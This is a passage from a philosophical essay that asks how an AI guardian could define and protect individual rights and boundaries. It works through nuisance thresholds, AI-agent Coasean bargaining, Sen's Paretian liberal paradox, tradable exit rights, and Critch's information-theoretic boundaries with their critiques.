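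The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack argues instead that anyone who counts every whiff of smoke as a violation has drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Rights exist for people to exercise, so a sensible set of rights must leave elbow room for starting a car in one's own drive or grilling in one's own back garden. The minor intrusions these acts cause don't cross a boundary at all. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) argues similarly that if things like the stone chip violate rights, then either everyone's rights are violated constantly or nobody can use their liberty.

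Mack's reply is a persuasive argument that there must be a threshold, but it doesn't establish where the threshold lies. Bridgman could say that he needed elbow room to pound sugar. People could exercise their rights under a limit of 40 decibels at the garden wall or a limit of 70, but those who want to meditate would prefer the lower limit, and those whose religion requires bells at dawn would prefer the higher.

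The limit could instead depend on whether anyone notices the crossing, but carbon monoxide kills people who notice nothing. In his companion paper *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel proposes giving up the assumption that every infringement is equally serious. A large social gain could then justify a large infringement, and a smaller gain could justify causing an itch. This deals sensibly with toasters, but a Mises Institute column reports the philosopher Nicola Mulkeen's objection that letting useful acts outweigh minor crossings makes rights less important than adding to social utility. People believe in rights partly because they don't want their protection to depend on such calculations.

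Custom might set the limit. Nozick thinks that a society that bars people with epilepsy from driving may have to compensate them, although any one of them might have driven all his life without hurting anybody. He doesn't think you owe anything to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. He explains the difference by asking whether people generally do the activity and whether it plays an important part in their lives. Driving met that test in America in 1974, but a ritual bonfire that mattered only to a small sect might not, even if it made less smoke than the neighbours' cars.

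The most defensible thresholds probably rest on interests that almost everyone has, such as sleep, health and being able to leave the house. A designer could set a noise limit using evidence about sleep without judging any religion false. The rule would still rank an hour of undisturbed sleep above bells at dawn, and some believers would say that this ranking is exactly what they dispute.

### Bargaining by AI agents

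If people could bargain over every bit of noise and exhaust, a guardian might not need many thresholds. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Seb Krier, proposes that AI agents could do this bargaining for them. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, rejects the idea of a single ruling AI. He imagines millions of agents, each representing one person, with a state that enforces contracts and basic rights. In his example, your child has asthma, so your agent quotes a high price for diesel trucks to use your street. A delivery truck's agent pays it or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents immediately drop the price.

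Nozick noticed that if a polluter costs every American twenty cents, the total is enormous but no individual would gain by suing. He proposed a business of "public's agents" to collect such payments for a yearly fee. AI could make that business much cheaper. Krier expects AI agents to find the people affected, learn what they want, negotiate for them and check that the other side pays, with the money held in automated escrow. He pictures the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition against a factory in a nanosecond. In the kitchen example, this would remove the £120 cost that kept the doctor and the confectioner from making a deal.

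Other work supports this part of the proposal. In the chapter *The Coasean Singularity*, economists expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements.

Agents would have more difficulty with people who refuse to sell. Krier considers a developer who needs the agreement of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, one of whom names an absurd price. He suggests that each owner privately enter the lowest sum he would accept, and that software turn these into one offer at a common price so that nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose the lowest sums three owners would accept are £10,000, £10,000 and £40,000. If they share the £60,000 total equally, the third gets £20,000, which he hasn't agreed to. If each gets the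 highest figure, the third owner consents, but he can raise the price by exaggerating.

Krier would also charge people who keep naming very high prices, for instance by taxing them on the value they claim. That would discourage bluffing, but also penalise Sobel's Hughes for an honest refusal. If the charge weakens his veto, his neighbours can pollute his air without his consent. That may well be a sensible way to run a city, but it departs from a rule that nobody may cross a boundary without consent.

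Krier himself says that agents can't decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He calls the starting allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash now. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. If Sturges would refuse to sell his quiet for less than £350 but could pay only £200 for it, the pounding stops if he starts with the right to quiet and continues if he doesn't. In that case, the use of the kitchen depends on who starts with the right, even when bargaining is free.

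Krier would begin with the rights that centuries of legal decisions have produced and let democracies change them. This is reasonable for a country that already has courts and elections. A guardian over many communities would have to choose whose courts to follow, and the Hutterites and their expelled members would disagree about that choice. Krier also wants people to settle some matters by paying and others, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes. Somebody has to sort disputes into those two groups before the agents can begin.

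He would keep some risks out of the market altogether. The state must forbid acts whose risks are catastrophic and have no acceptable price, such as releasing a deadly pathogen, rather than leave them to bargaining. The threshold problem then returns for dangers far larger than exhaust. A laboratory that runs a one-in-a-million risk of starting a pandemic while looking for a vaccine falls somewhere between the delivery truck and the terrorist, and the agents can't negotiate over its work until someone has decided whether that work is open to bargaining or forbidden.

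## Sen's proof that private spheres can conflict with unanimous preference

Krier's agents can start bargaining only once someone has decided what each person controls. Suppose a designer has settled this for a few matters that seem to be nobody else's business, such as the colour of your bedroom walls or whether you sleep on your back. A guardian that protects even these choices may leave everyone with an outcome they all like less than another they could have had. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). "Paretian" refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto's principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

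### One copy of a scandalous novel

Sen's example has two men, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either the prude reads it (a), the lewd man reads it (b), or nobody does (c). The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, so he ranks the options c, a, b. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and he would rather read it himself than see it wasted, so he ranks them a, b, c.

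A planner who wants to respect private choices compares the options in pairs. The only difference between a and c is whether the prude reads, so his preference decides, and c ranks above a. The only difference between b and c is whether the lewd man reads, so b ranks above c. Both men prefer a to b, so a ranks above b. The ranking is circular, so whichever option the planner picks, another ranks above it.

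*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two choices aren't independent, because at most one man can read the book. A second copy doesn't remove the problem, though. Suppose the men rank the four possible results like this, with 1 as the best:

| Result | Prude | Lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 1 | 4 |
| Only the prude reads | 2 | 2 |
| Only the lewd man reads | 3 | 3 |
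| Both read | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other man does, the prude does better by not reading and the lewd man does better by reading. If each decides for himself, only the lewd man reads. This is the third choice of both, although they could both have had their second, in which only the prude reads. The economist Ben Fine noticed in 1975 that this is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best move leaves both worse off than if they had both done something else.

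### The conditions of the theorem

Sen was looking for a rule that takes everyone's ranking and produces a social preference. The social preference must give every finite set of options a best member, one that is at least as good as each of the others. That is a modest demand, since it only stops the ranking from running in a circle. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture on Sen's paper, sets out the three conditions that no such rule can meet together:

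- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer for every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- *Minimal liberalism*: there are at least two people who are each decisive over at least one pair of options. If such a person prefers x to y, society ranks x above y, and if he prefers y to x, society ranks y above x.

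The proof gives only two people one protected choice each, but it also applies to more generous forms of liberalism. A constitution that protects a thousand choices for everyone also protects one for the prude and one for the lewd man, so it has the same problem. Adding more people doesn't remove the problem, since the newcomers might all agree that a is better than b. The proof doesn't even need all of minimal liberalism, because each man needs power in only one direction, the prude to keep c above a and the lewd man to keep b above c.

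The planner could choose an option without having a consistent ranking. Geist describes a rule that, when only two options are available, picks a over b, b over c and c over a, and when all three are available, picks a. This rule satisfies Sen's conditions as worded, because they only compare pairs, but it makes the prude read the book. If the conditions instead forbid choosing any option when a protected or unanimous preference favors another available one, they rule out all three.

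### Preferences about other people's lives

The conflict arises because each man cares what the other reads. If the prude cared only about his own reading, he would have no reason to prefer a to b, so the unanimous preference that completes the circle would disappear. A designer might therefore tell the guardian to ignore nosy preferences.

To ignore nosy preferences, the guardian would first have to recognise them. Geist suggests that the prude may be worried about how the lewd man will behave after reading the book, which is closer to ordinary concern for safety than to nosiness. Some believers think they will answer to God for their neighbours' sins, and a guardian that ignored their wish to prevent those sins would be taking a side on whether that belief is true.

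John Stuart Mill's liberalism offers another test. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) sets out a version in which a change is acceptable if at least one person in some group prefers it, the rest of the group prefer it or are indifferent, and it doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone outside the group. This test can differ from unanimity when people's preferences don't match their own welfare. For example, the lewd man may read the book even if the prude objects, as long as it harms nobody.

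Mill's test doesn't break the circle, however. Suppose neither man's welfare depends on what the other reads. Starting from a, the prude may put the book down, which gives c. The lewd man may then pick it up, which gives b. Both prefer a to b, so they may change back to a, and the prude may put the book down again.

A recent theorem avoids the conflict by shrinking the private sphere. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) lets a person's preference decide between two options only if everyone else's utility is the same under both, whatever happens. It describes the social preferences that satisfy this kind of liberalism together with a restricted form of unanimity. But utility here reflects what people prefer, and each man has strong feelings about what the other reads, so the rule wouldn't protect either man's reading. Under a guardian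 that followed this rule, a daughter's choice of religion would lose its protection if her mother cared which one she chose.

Changing the definition of freedom doesn't seem to help much. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that this freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and leads to a version of the same paradox. It also argues that Pettit would find it harder to escape the paradox by restricting the preferences people may have. That makes sense, because someone who is safe only while her neighbours happen to be tolerant isn't free on his account. Mapping Ignorance describes a further extension by the philosopher Hun Chung, who proved that the conflict can still occur when people understand and describe the same events differently, though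 some had hoped that allowing for such differences would soften it.

### Nozick's reply

Nozick thought Sen had misdescribed rights. If you have a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and choose Massachusetts, nobody needs to rank the worlds in which you live in New York, because you have removed them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made". Society chooses only among the options left after people have exercised their rights.

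This gets rid of the circle. The prude removes a by declining to read, and the lewd man removes c by reading, which leaves b. But both men prefer a to b. Nozick accepts that rights can have such results, so he keeps the private sphere and gives up the guarantee that unanimous preferences will prevail. He also counts Sen's theorem as support for his argument that fixed patterns require constant interference.

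Nozick also requires rights to be "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise theirs at once. Two rights to read the only copy are not co-possible, because both men might want it on the same evening, so somebody must own the book. If the prude owns it, he can leave it on the shelf, and since c is his favourite result, there is no alternative that both men prefer. The conflict with unanimity appears only if the lewd man owns the book or may use it. Applying Nozick's reply to the book therefore requires a baseline of ownership, as the court's decision did in *Sturges v Bridgman*.

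### Rights as permitted actions

Later writers developed Nozick's idea using game forms, which list the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions. On this account, a right is a set of permitted actions rather than power over how society ranks outcomes.

Geist gives an example from Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) that shows the difference. Two people, here called Tom and Rosa, must each put on a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's choice. Tom wants to match, and Rosa wants to differ. Tom most prefers both in white, then both in blue, then himself in blue with Rosa in white, and last himself in white with Rosa in blue. Rosa most prefers Tom in blue with herself in white, then the reverse, then both in white, and last both in blue. If each avoids the shirt that could lead to their worst result, Tom wears blue and Rosa wears white.

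Tom would have preferred both shirts to be white, which differs from what happened only in the colour of his own shirt. If he is decisive over that pair in Sen's sense, society has violated his right. Yet he chose his shirt freely and nobody stopped him. The game-form account is more sensible here, and it also fits what a guardian would do, which is to stop people from forcing a shirt onto Tom.

Defining rights as game forms doesn't remove the paradox, though. In the two-copy version of Sen's example, which is already a game form, both men use only their permitted actions and end up with a result that neither prefers. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) notes that other economists have proved several natural variants of the impossibility for rights defined this way.

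Someone must also decide which actions to permit. Sen made this point in reply to Gaertner and his co-authors, and Gotoh and colleagues illustrate it with a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place. In a formal list of possible actions, choosing whether to smoke looks just like choosing a shirt, since the smoker can make either choice whatever the other person does. Hardly anybody thinks the choice of shirt needs a public decision, but smoking pits a claim to smoke against a claim to clean air.

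In 1976 the economist Michael Farrell proposed separating private matters from social ones before ranking anything, but he admitted that "no Liberal Partition can be determined without value judgements and political disputation". Gotoh and colleagues try to bring that dispute into the theory by letting people rank both outcomes and the procedures for reaching them. They identify conditions under which a society could choose its rights this way and still leave everyone in charge of purely personal matters. But their model starts with a list of those matters, which a designer would still have to write.

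### Waiving a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard tried to keep both rights and unanimity by letting people waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes a Gibbard right as alienable, meaning that its holder can give it up. In the example, if both men insist on their rights, the lewd man reads the book, which is the prude's last choice. The prude does better by waiving his right not to read, because he then reads the book himself (outcome *a*), which is his second choice and the lewd man's first.

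The waiver works only if it binds the prude. Once the lewd man gives up the book, the prude's best move is to put it down, since he prefers c to a. The lewd man can foresee this and will keep the book unless someone can hold the prude to his word. A planner could calculate from the rankings that the prude would gain by waiving his right and then treat it as waived, but that would make him read a novel he never agreed to read.

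So the men need a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man doesn't. Krier's agents could draft it instantly. An ordinary court would have trouble telling whether the prude was reading or just turning the pages, but a superintelligent guardian might be able to. The guardian would also have to decide whether to make him continue if he wanted to stop at page 50.

If the guardian enforces the contract, it forces the prude to read a book in his own home because he once agreed to. If it doesn't, the contract is worthless, and both men end up with an outcome they like less than the one they were willing to sign for. The guardian could make the prude pay damages instead, but he will break the contract if the damages are small, and if they are ruinous he has little more choice than if he were forced to read.

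### Whether the exit right can be traded

The same contract can be about leaving. A sister and brother live on a strict island, and the next boat has one seat. The sister is devout and wants them both to stay. If one must go, she would rather go herself, because she trusts her own faith more than his. Her brother most wants her to see the world. His second choice is to go himself, and his last is for both to stay. These are the prude's and the lewd man's rankings, with leaving in place of reading.

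An exit right gives each of them a protected choice, so a guardian that guaranteed only exit for these two people would meet Sen's condition of minimal liberalism. If both use their rights as they please, the brother takes the boat. Both would prefer the sister to take it, so they might sign a contract under which she leaves and he promises to stay for good. To enforce the contract, the guardian would have to put the frightened sister on the boat and later stop her brother from following.

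A guardian that enforces both contracts on the general principle that competent adults may trade their rights has no reason to make an exception for the right to leave. It must also hold a monk to his vow never to leave and Hutterites to a promise to stay. The extreme case is voluntary slavery, which Nozick was willing to allow, where someone sells all their later choices at once. A guardian's enforcement would also rule out escape, which some human slaves have managed.

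A guardian that refuses both contracts because protected choices can't be traded protects the right to leave. But that rule would also stop Sturges from selling his right to quiet to Bridgman, and it would void most of the bargains Krier hopes for. Gotoh and colleagues deny that one proposed scheme for trading rights counts as a libertarian solution to Sen's paradox. Few people would want to ban all such trades, though, so a designer will probably look for a reason to treat the right to leave differently.

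Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should be able to bind themselves because their freedom matters, and that a man who sells himself into slavery ends that freedom for good. This is a strong argument against slavery, but a weaker one against the brother's promise, which leaves him free to do anything he likes on the island.

A better reason may be that the guardian relies on the exit right to tell whether people still consent. It lets communities impose harsh rules because their members can leave, and it treats staying as a sign of consent. Once a member has signed away the right to leave, his staying no longer shows that he consents. A designer can accept this argument without thinking that life on the island is worse than life elsewhere, and can still let people sell their quiet.

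The argument assumes that what a person wants now should count for more than what he promised ten years ago. Many people would agree, but some monks take vows so that a later change of heart won't release them. The guardian would let such a monk keep his vow for as long as he wanted to, but the monk might reply that a promise he can drop whenever he likes isn't a vow.

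## Critch's mathematical definition of a boundary

In every dispute so far, someone had to decide what belonged to whom before a guardian could tell who was interfering. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define boundaries without that step. His *«Boundaries», Part 1* presents boundaries as a concept missing from game theory and bargaining theory. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines them in terms of causes and information, without mentioning rights. Critch thinks boundaries can play a special role in bargaining because they have a "(relatively) objective" meaning. Two observers with opposing religions could in principle measure the same boundary and get the same number. If he is right, a guardian could locate a person's boundary by measuring it, without needing a court to rule on it.

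### Information and Markov blankets

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. A coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time has about 0.29 bits, because you can nearly always guess the result. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the uncertainty is the binary entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

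The mutual information of two things, written I(X; Y), is how much learning one reduces your uncertainty about the other. If a clerk copies the result of a fair coin toss onto a card, the card and the coin share one bit. If he copies it correctly only 95 percent of the time, they share about 0.71 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is how much learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X when you already know Z. It is zero exactly when Y provides no information about X beyond what Z provides.

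Suppose a prisoner's only contact with the outside is notes passed through a hatch. His mood depends on how a war is going, but if you have read every note, you can't learn anything more about his mood from news of the war. Variables that separate two things statistically, as the notes separate the prisoner from the war, are called a Markov blanket. The term comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used Markov blankets to describe the edges of living things, and Critch's definition is similar to his.

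### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch treats the world as a series of complete states, each of which produces the next, possibly with some chance involved. He divides each state into four parts:

- The viscera, V, are the interior of a living system, such as a person's brain and organs.
- The active boundary, A, is the part of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, such as a moving hand.
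- The passive boundary, P, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on a retina.
- The environment, E, is everything else.

Every detail of the world must belong to exactly one part, but the parts don't have to be separate regions of space. Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

He then defines two kinds of leak. A prime marks the next time step, and Agg stands for some way of combining all the steps, such as an average or a maximum.

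Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Suppose you know everything about a woman's current state, including what is in her mind, what her hands are doing and what is reaching her senses, and you want to predict her next state. Infiltration is zero if knowing about the rest of the world wouldn't improve your prediction. Infiltration is positive if that knowledge would help, as it would if someone were about to slip a drug into her blood without her noticing. Exfiltration runs in the other direction. It is positive if knowing her inner state helps you predict her surroundings better than you could from her actions alone, as it would if someone had a device that read her thoughts.

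When both are zero, the inside and outside affect each other only through perception and action. Real boundaries leak a little, so Critch calls his concept an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has one channel inward and another outward.

In the comments on the post, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant doubted that every part of a boundary is either active or passive, since both sides might control a part, as with a hand during a handshake, or neither might. Critch suggested dividing the boundary with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each party credit for its average contribution to a joint result. Garrabrant thought forcing such a split was a little too approximate for his taste.

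### Consent as accordance with a decision rule

For a system to be alive, Critch requires not only a leak-proof boundary but also a decision-making process, carried out by the boundary and viscera, that keeps the system going. He represents this process as a decision rule, which takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule leaves out E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A rule fits over a period if its errors stay small throughout. If the system does something that ends its own life, the rule soon stops fitting. A good fit shows only that the rule predicts what the system will do, not that the system decides wisely.

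Critch uses the rule to explain how something can cross a boundary without violating it. In one example, two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes and exchange DNA. Alex's rule leads Alex to open up. If this leaves Bailey's rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary. The idea extends to people. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), about a researcher who wants to use boundaries in a plan for AI safety, gives the example of a patient who consents to being cut by a surgeon.

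The account works less well for people than for paramecia, whose consent nobody expects to be informed or free. If a robber threatens a woman and she hands over her purse, the threat has reached her through her ears and she has followed her decision rule, which for a sensible person is to comply. By Critch's standard, she has opened her boundary in accordance with her own rule, which predicts her actions as accurately under threat as without one. To call the robbery a violation, a guardian would still need the baseline that this definition was supposed to replace.

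Critch might reply that the robber hasn't respected her boundary because the purse lies inside it, but whether it does depends on how someone drew the boundary. The orchard in the first section has the same problem. The hungry man takes something from inside the living system if that system includes the owner's trees, but not if it is only the owner's body.

### A world with two bits

A small example shows what infiltration measures. Suppose V and E are one bit each. E is a fair coin, A never changes, and P carries no information about E. At each step, with probability ε, the environment overwrites V with the value of E. Otherwise V stays the same.

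If you know V but not E, the chance that V will change is ε/2, because the environment overwrites it with probability ε and the new value differs half the time. Your uncertainty about the next V is therefore H(ε/2). If you also know E, your uncertainty is zero when E matches V, because V can't change, and H(ε) when they differ, because V then changes with probability ε. These cases are equally likely, so your average uncertainty is ½H(ε). Infiltration is the difference between the uncertainty without E and with it, H(ε/2) − ½H(ε).

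| Chance of overwriting (ε) | Infiltration per step, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 |

The resulting values are sensible. A sealed system scores zero, a system that the environment rewrites at every step scores the full bit, and one with rare intrusions scores low.

Now let V = 0 mean that a man is blind and V = 1 mean that he can see. The environment can change V only by curing him if he is blind or blinding him if he can see. Infiltration is the same in both cases, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change the formula. This makes the measure neutral, but it can't be used alone, because a guardian that only minimised infiltration would try as hard to prevent the cure as the injury.

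The score also depends on how predictable the intrusion is. Suppose a jailer drugs a prisoner's food on some nights, and the drug always puts him to sleep. Without it he lies awake. If the jailer decides by tossing a coin in secret, infiltration is one bit a night. If he drugs the food every night, infiltration is zero, because his decision never varies. It is also zero if he tosses a coin but announces the result each evening. The prisoner hears the announcement, so it is part of P, and the coin adds no information beyond what is already in P. The prisoner still has no choice about the drug. A decision rule could even describe him perfectly, by having him fall asleep on the announced nights.

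That is a serious problem for a guardian, because the worst oppressors are often predictable, and warning someone isn't the same as asking permission. It arises because mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another over a range of possible histories, whether or not it is the cause. Someone has to choose the probability distribution over histories that Critch's formulas need. Nightly drugging registers as an influence if that distribution includes histories in which the jailer leaves the food alone, but not if it includes only what the jailer actually does. Critch could say that physics supplies one true distribution, starting from the world's actual initial state, but a jailer who was almost certain to drug the food would score almost nothing under it.

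Bits don't measure importance either. Critch's variables describe the world down to the last molecule, so heat from a stove can carry far more information into a man's body than a small change to his memory. The way scores from different time steps are combined also matters. If an attacker's intrusion scores one bit in one second of an eighty-year life and zero in the other 2.5 billion or so, the average is practically zero, but the maximum is one bit. A guardian that used the maximum would catch the attack, but it would score a lifetime of such attacks no higher than a single one.

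### Locked doors

Infiltration also misses confinement. If a community locks its gate, a woman who wants to leave can see the gate, push it and feel that it won't open. Her infiltration is zero, because everything that reaches her comes through her senses and her muscles still move as she decides. A guardian that only kept people's infiltration low would therefore have no reason to open the gate, so the right to leave needs a separate basis.

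A related quantity, called empowerment, does reflect the gate. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets out the original definition, in which empowerment is the largest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry into the state that follows. If the outcome of each action is certain, this is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can bring about. A woman who can reach 16 places has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. If someone locks her in a hall where she can reach only four, she has 2 bits.

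If a designer told the guardian to keep everyone's empowerment above some minimum, the guardian would again need a baseline, because a wall around an orchard can raise the owner's empowerment while lowering a hungry man's.

People's influence on one another also limits what a designer can promise. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can influence it. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, so others have some power over anyone who can learn from them. They also find a tension between an agent's plasticity and its own empowerment. Unlike infiltration, plasticity includes influence that arrives through the senses. A guardian that removed that influence too would leave people unable to learn from one another.

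### Things that move

Even if infiltration measured the right thing, a guardian would first have to find the boundaries. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski (2023) argues that Markov blankets can't be used to locate anything that moves in response to its surroundings, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat.

Suppose the variables in a model of the world are small regions of space at particular times. A hare sits at a fork in a path and will run left or right depending on where a noise comes from. A blanket of this kind is a fixed set of variables that has to work for every outcome, so it can't be chosen after the hare runs. If it surrounds both paths, it contains a lot of air. If it surrounds only the places where the hare is certain to be, it no longer contains the hare once the hare runs.

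Another researcher, John Wentworth, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow because it included only the variables the model starts with. A blanket can be any quantity you can calculate from those variables, such as the temperature of the hare's skin, wherever the skin happens to be. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument. Critch's definition already allows for such quantities, since it makes the boundary a function of the entire state of the world.

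The reply is incomplete. Calculating the temperature of the hare's skin requires a procedure for finding the hare, and Wentworth himself thought the simplest version of the theory lacked some piece about where the agent is. Eisenstat was only partly satisfied. If the blanket can be any quantity, it may no longer fit neatly into a diagram of causes and effects, which would make it harder to distinguish inputs from outputs. Critch needs that distinction because infiltration is influence that bypasses the input.

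### Whether boundaries belong to the world or to a model

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, criticises how Friston and his followers use Markov blankets. Friston's free energy principle holds, roughly, that anything which keeps itself separate from its surroundings can be treated as making inferences about them. The paper distinguishes two things that this literature calls a Markov blanket. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model. It helps a scientist decide which variables she can ignore, and it implies nothing about where an animal ends. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real edge in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues think that mathematics alone supports only Pearl blankets, and that the case for Friston blankets needs further assumptions and rests mostly on them.

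The criticism wasn't aimed at Critch, who rejects some of the ideas it targets. He doesn't think living things minimise free energy, and he thinks many organisms settle for good enough results. He also starts from the full state of the world, so he can't be accused of mistaking a simplified model for the real thing. But a guardian needs real boundaries, because it will use force to defend them. Critch gets from the mathematics to real boundaries by assuming a way of dividing the world into four parts and a distribution over histories. His formulas measure how much a given division leaks, but they don't determine which division to use.

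Choosing the division that leaks least doesn't work either, because a boundary around the entire universe has nothing outside it and therefore zero infiltration. Critch's requirement of a self-perpetuating decision process is meant to exclude silly cases, but it still allows overlapping ones, since a cell, a person and a nation can all meet it.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives blankets a smaller role, as a way of redescribing a system that already qualifies as an agent on other grounds, in particular because it is organised to maintain itself. On that view, a guardian would have to recognise living things first and could then use blankets to describe them.

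### Frame-dependence

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument. They start from a common account of agency, in which a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that establishing any of these requires first making choices that the system doesn't dictate. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

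For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick seems to be part of him when he feels his way with it, but at other times it is just something in his hand. For goals, they point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be interpreted as having the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. Ruling out this interpretation requires some principle about which goals are meaningful.

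The argument is philosophical, and they say it still needs a formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that the argument makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes instead to rank systems by how they process information and reserve agency for the highest of three classes. That might help a guardian decide whether something is an agent, but it wouldn't settle whether Bohr's stick is part of one.

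Even with frame-dependence, some frames are better than others. A frame that put half of a man's brain outside his boundary would show enormous infiltration, since the two halves constantly affect each other. We could use Critch's measure to rule out that frame without judging how the man should live. It's harder to use the measure to decide whether a blind man's boundary includes his cane. If it does, a thief who snatches the cane crosses that boundary, just as he would by taking a finger. For most people, the same question arises about a phone, a home or a family.

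The Hutterites and the members they expelled disagreed partly about whether to protect the colony or the individual. If the colony is the living system, a teacher who tells its children about other ways of life is an outside influence, and a rule that keeps her out maintains the colony's boundary. If each child is a living system, the same rule controls what reaches the child's senses. Critch's definition can describe either system, so a designer needs some other basis for choosing which to protect.

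Some people also have no settled boundary under any frame. A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked when a baby that has grown inside its mother acquires one, and how to describe someone who gradually loses the ability to act as he dies. The definition allows boundaries to be approximate, so it could describe both cases as matters of degree. Possati's *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) goes further, giving every point in space a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the inside and outside are separated there. With either approach, a guardian would still have to choose the degree at which protection begins, as it had to with noise and exhaust.

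### Searching for boundaries in simulated worlds

Two recent experiments tried to find blankets in simulations, where the researcher can see everything. The first, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026), used a simulated chemical system in which spots of one substance grow, divide, compete for another substance and die. The spots behave a little like bacteria and have visible edges. Pearson tested whether a spot's edge separates its inside from its outside in the way Friston's principle requires.

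The edge of a spot did not work as a good blanket. Across 96,315 observations, the concentration inside a spot and the concentration just outside it shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Pearson then took into account the flow of chemicals across the edge. A good blanket would have brought the figure close to zero, but it rose to 0.130. He thinks it rose because the flow depends on both sides. Suppose two friends each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the tosses match. The tosses are independent, but once you see whether the lamp is lit, you can work out one toss from the other. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow, the figure fell only from 0.075 to 0.061.

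A band of the surrounding chemicals, about as thick as the spot's radius, did separate inside from outside. Beyond that band, almost no dependence remained. But when Pearson placed imaginary disks in the gaps between spots, where there was no organism, an even thinner band separated those too. The separation came from how chemicals spread over short distances, so it didn't distinguish the spots from the gaps between them.

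Pearson's experiment doesn't refute Critch's definition, because Pearson compared the inside and outside at the same instant, whereas Critch takes the present interior as given and asks what affects the interior at the next moment. The experiment does bear on how a guardian would use the definition, because whether the boundary worked depended on the choice of boundary variable, and empty space passed the same test as the organisms. In Critch's theory, only the requirement of a decision process could distinguish the organisms from empty space.

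The thick band also suggests a difficulty with Critch's time steps, which he doesn't consider crucial. If each step lasts a second, a bullet can go from a gun to a man's heart within one step, and infiltration is positive. With steps of a millionth of a second, the bullet reaches his skin before his heart. If his skin belongs to the passive boundary, the bullet has come in through P, and infiltration may be close to zero. The theory can still detect the killing, because the decision rule would stop fitting once he died, but a wound he survived would be harder to detect.

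In the second experiment, *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) simulated several simple agents in a shared environment, recorded all the variables without labels, and wrote a program to recover the agents from them. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak, ε. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups.

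When agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one. It also merged agents that did exactly the same thing, such as solar panels in different places that respond to the same sunlight. Zarncke came to think this made sense, since the merged agents weren't independent. He notes that all real boundaries leak, and that agents must leak to learn or cooperate.

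This result is worrying for a guardian. People who eat, work and pray together share far more information than strangers do, so a program like Zarncke's would presumably merge a Hutterite colony into one agent sooner than a town of commuters. It would then no longer recognize the colony's unhappy members as separate agents. A designer could prevent this by requiring smaller groups, but he would do so only because he had already decided that individuals matter.

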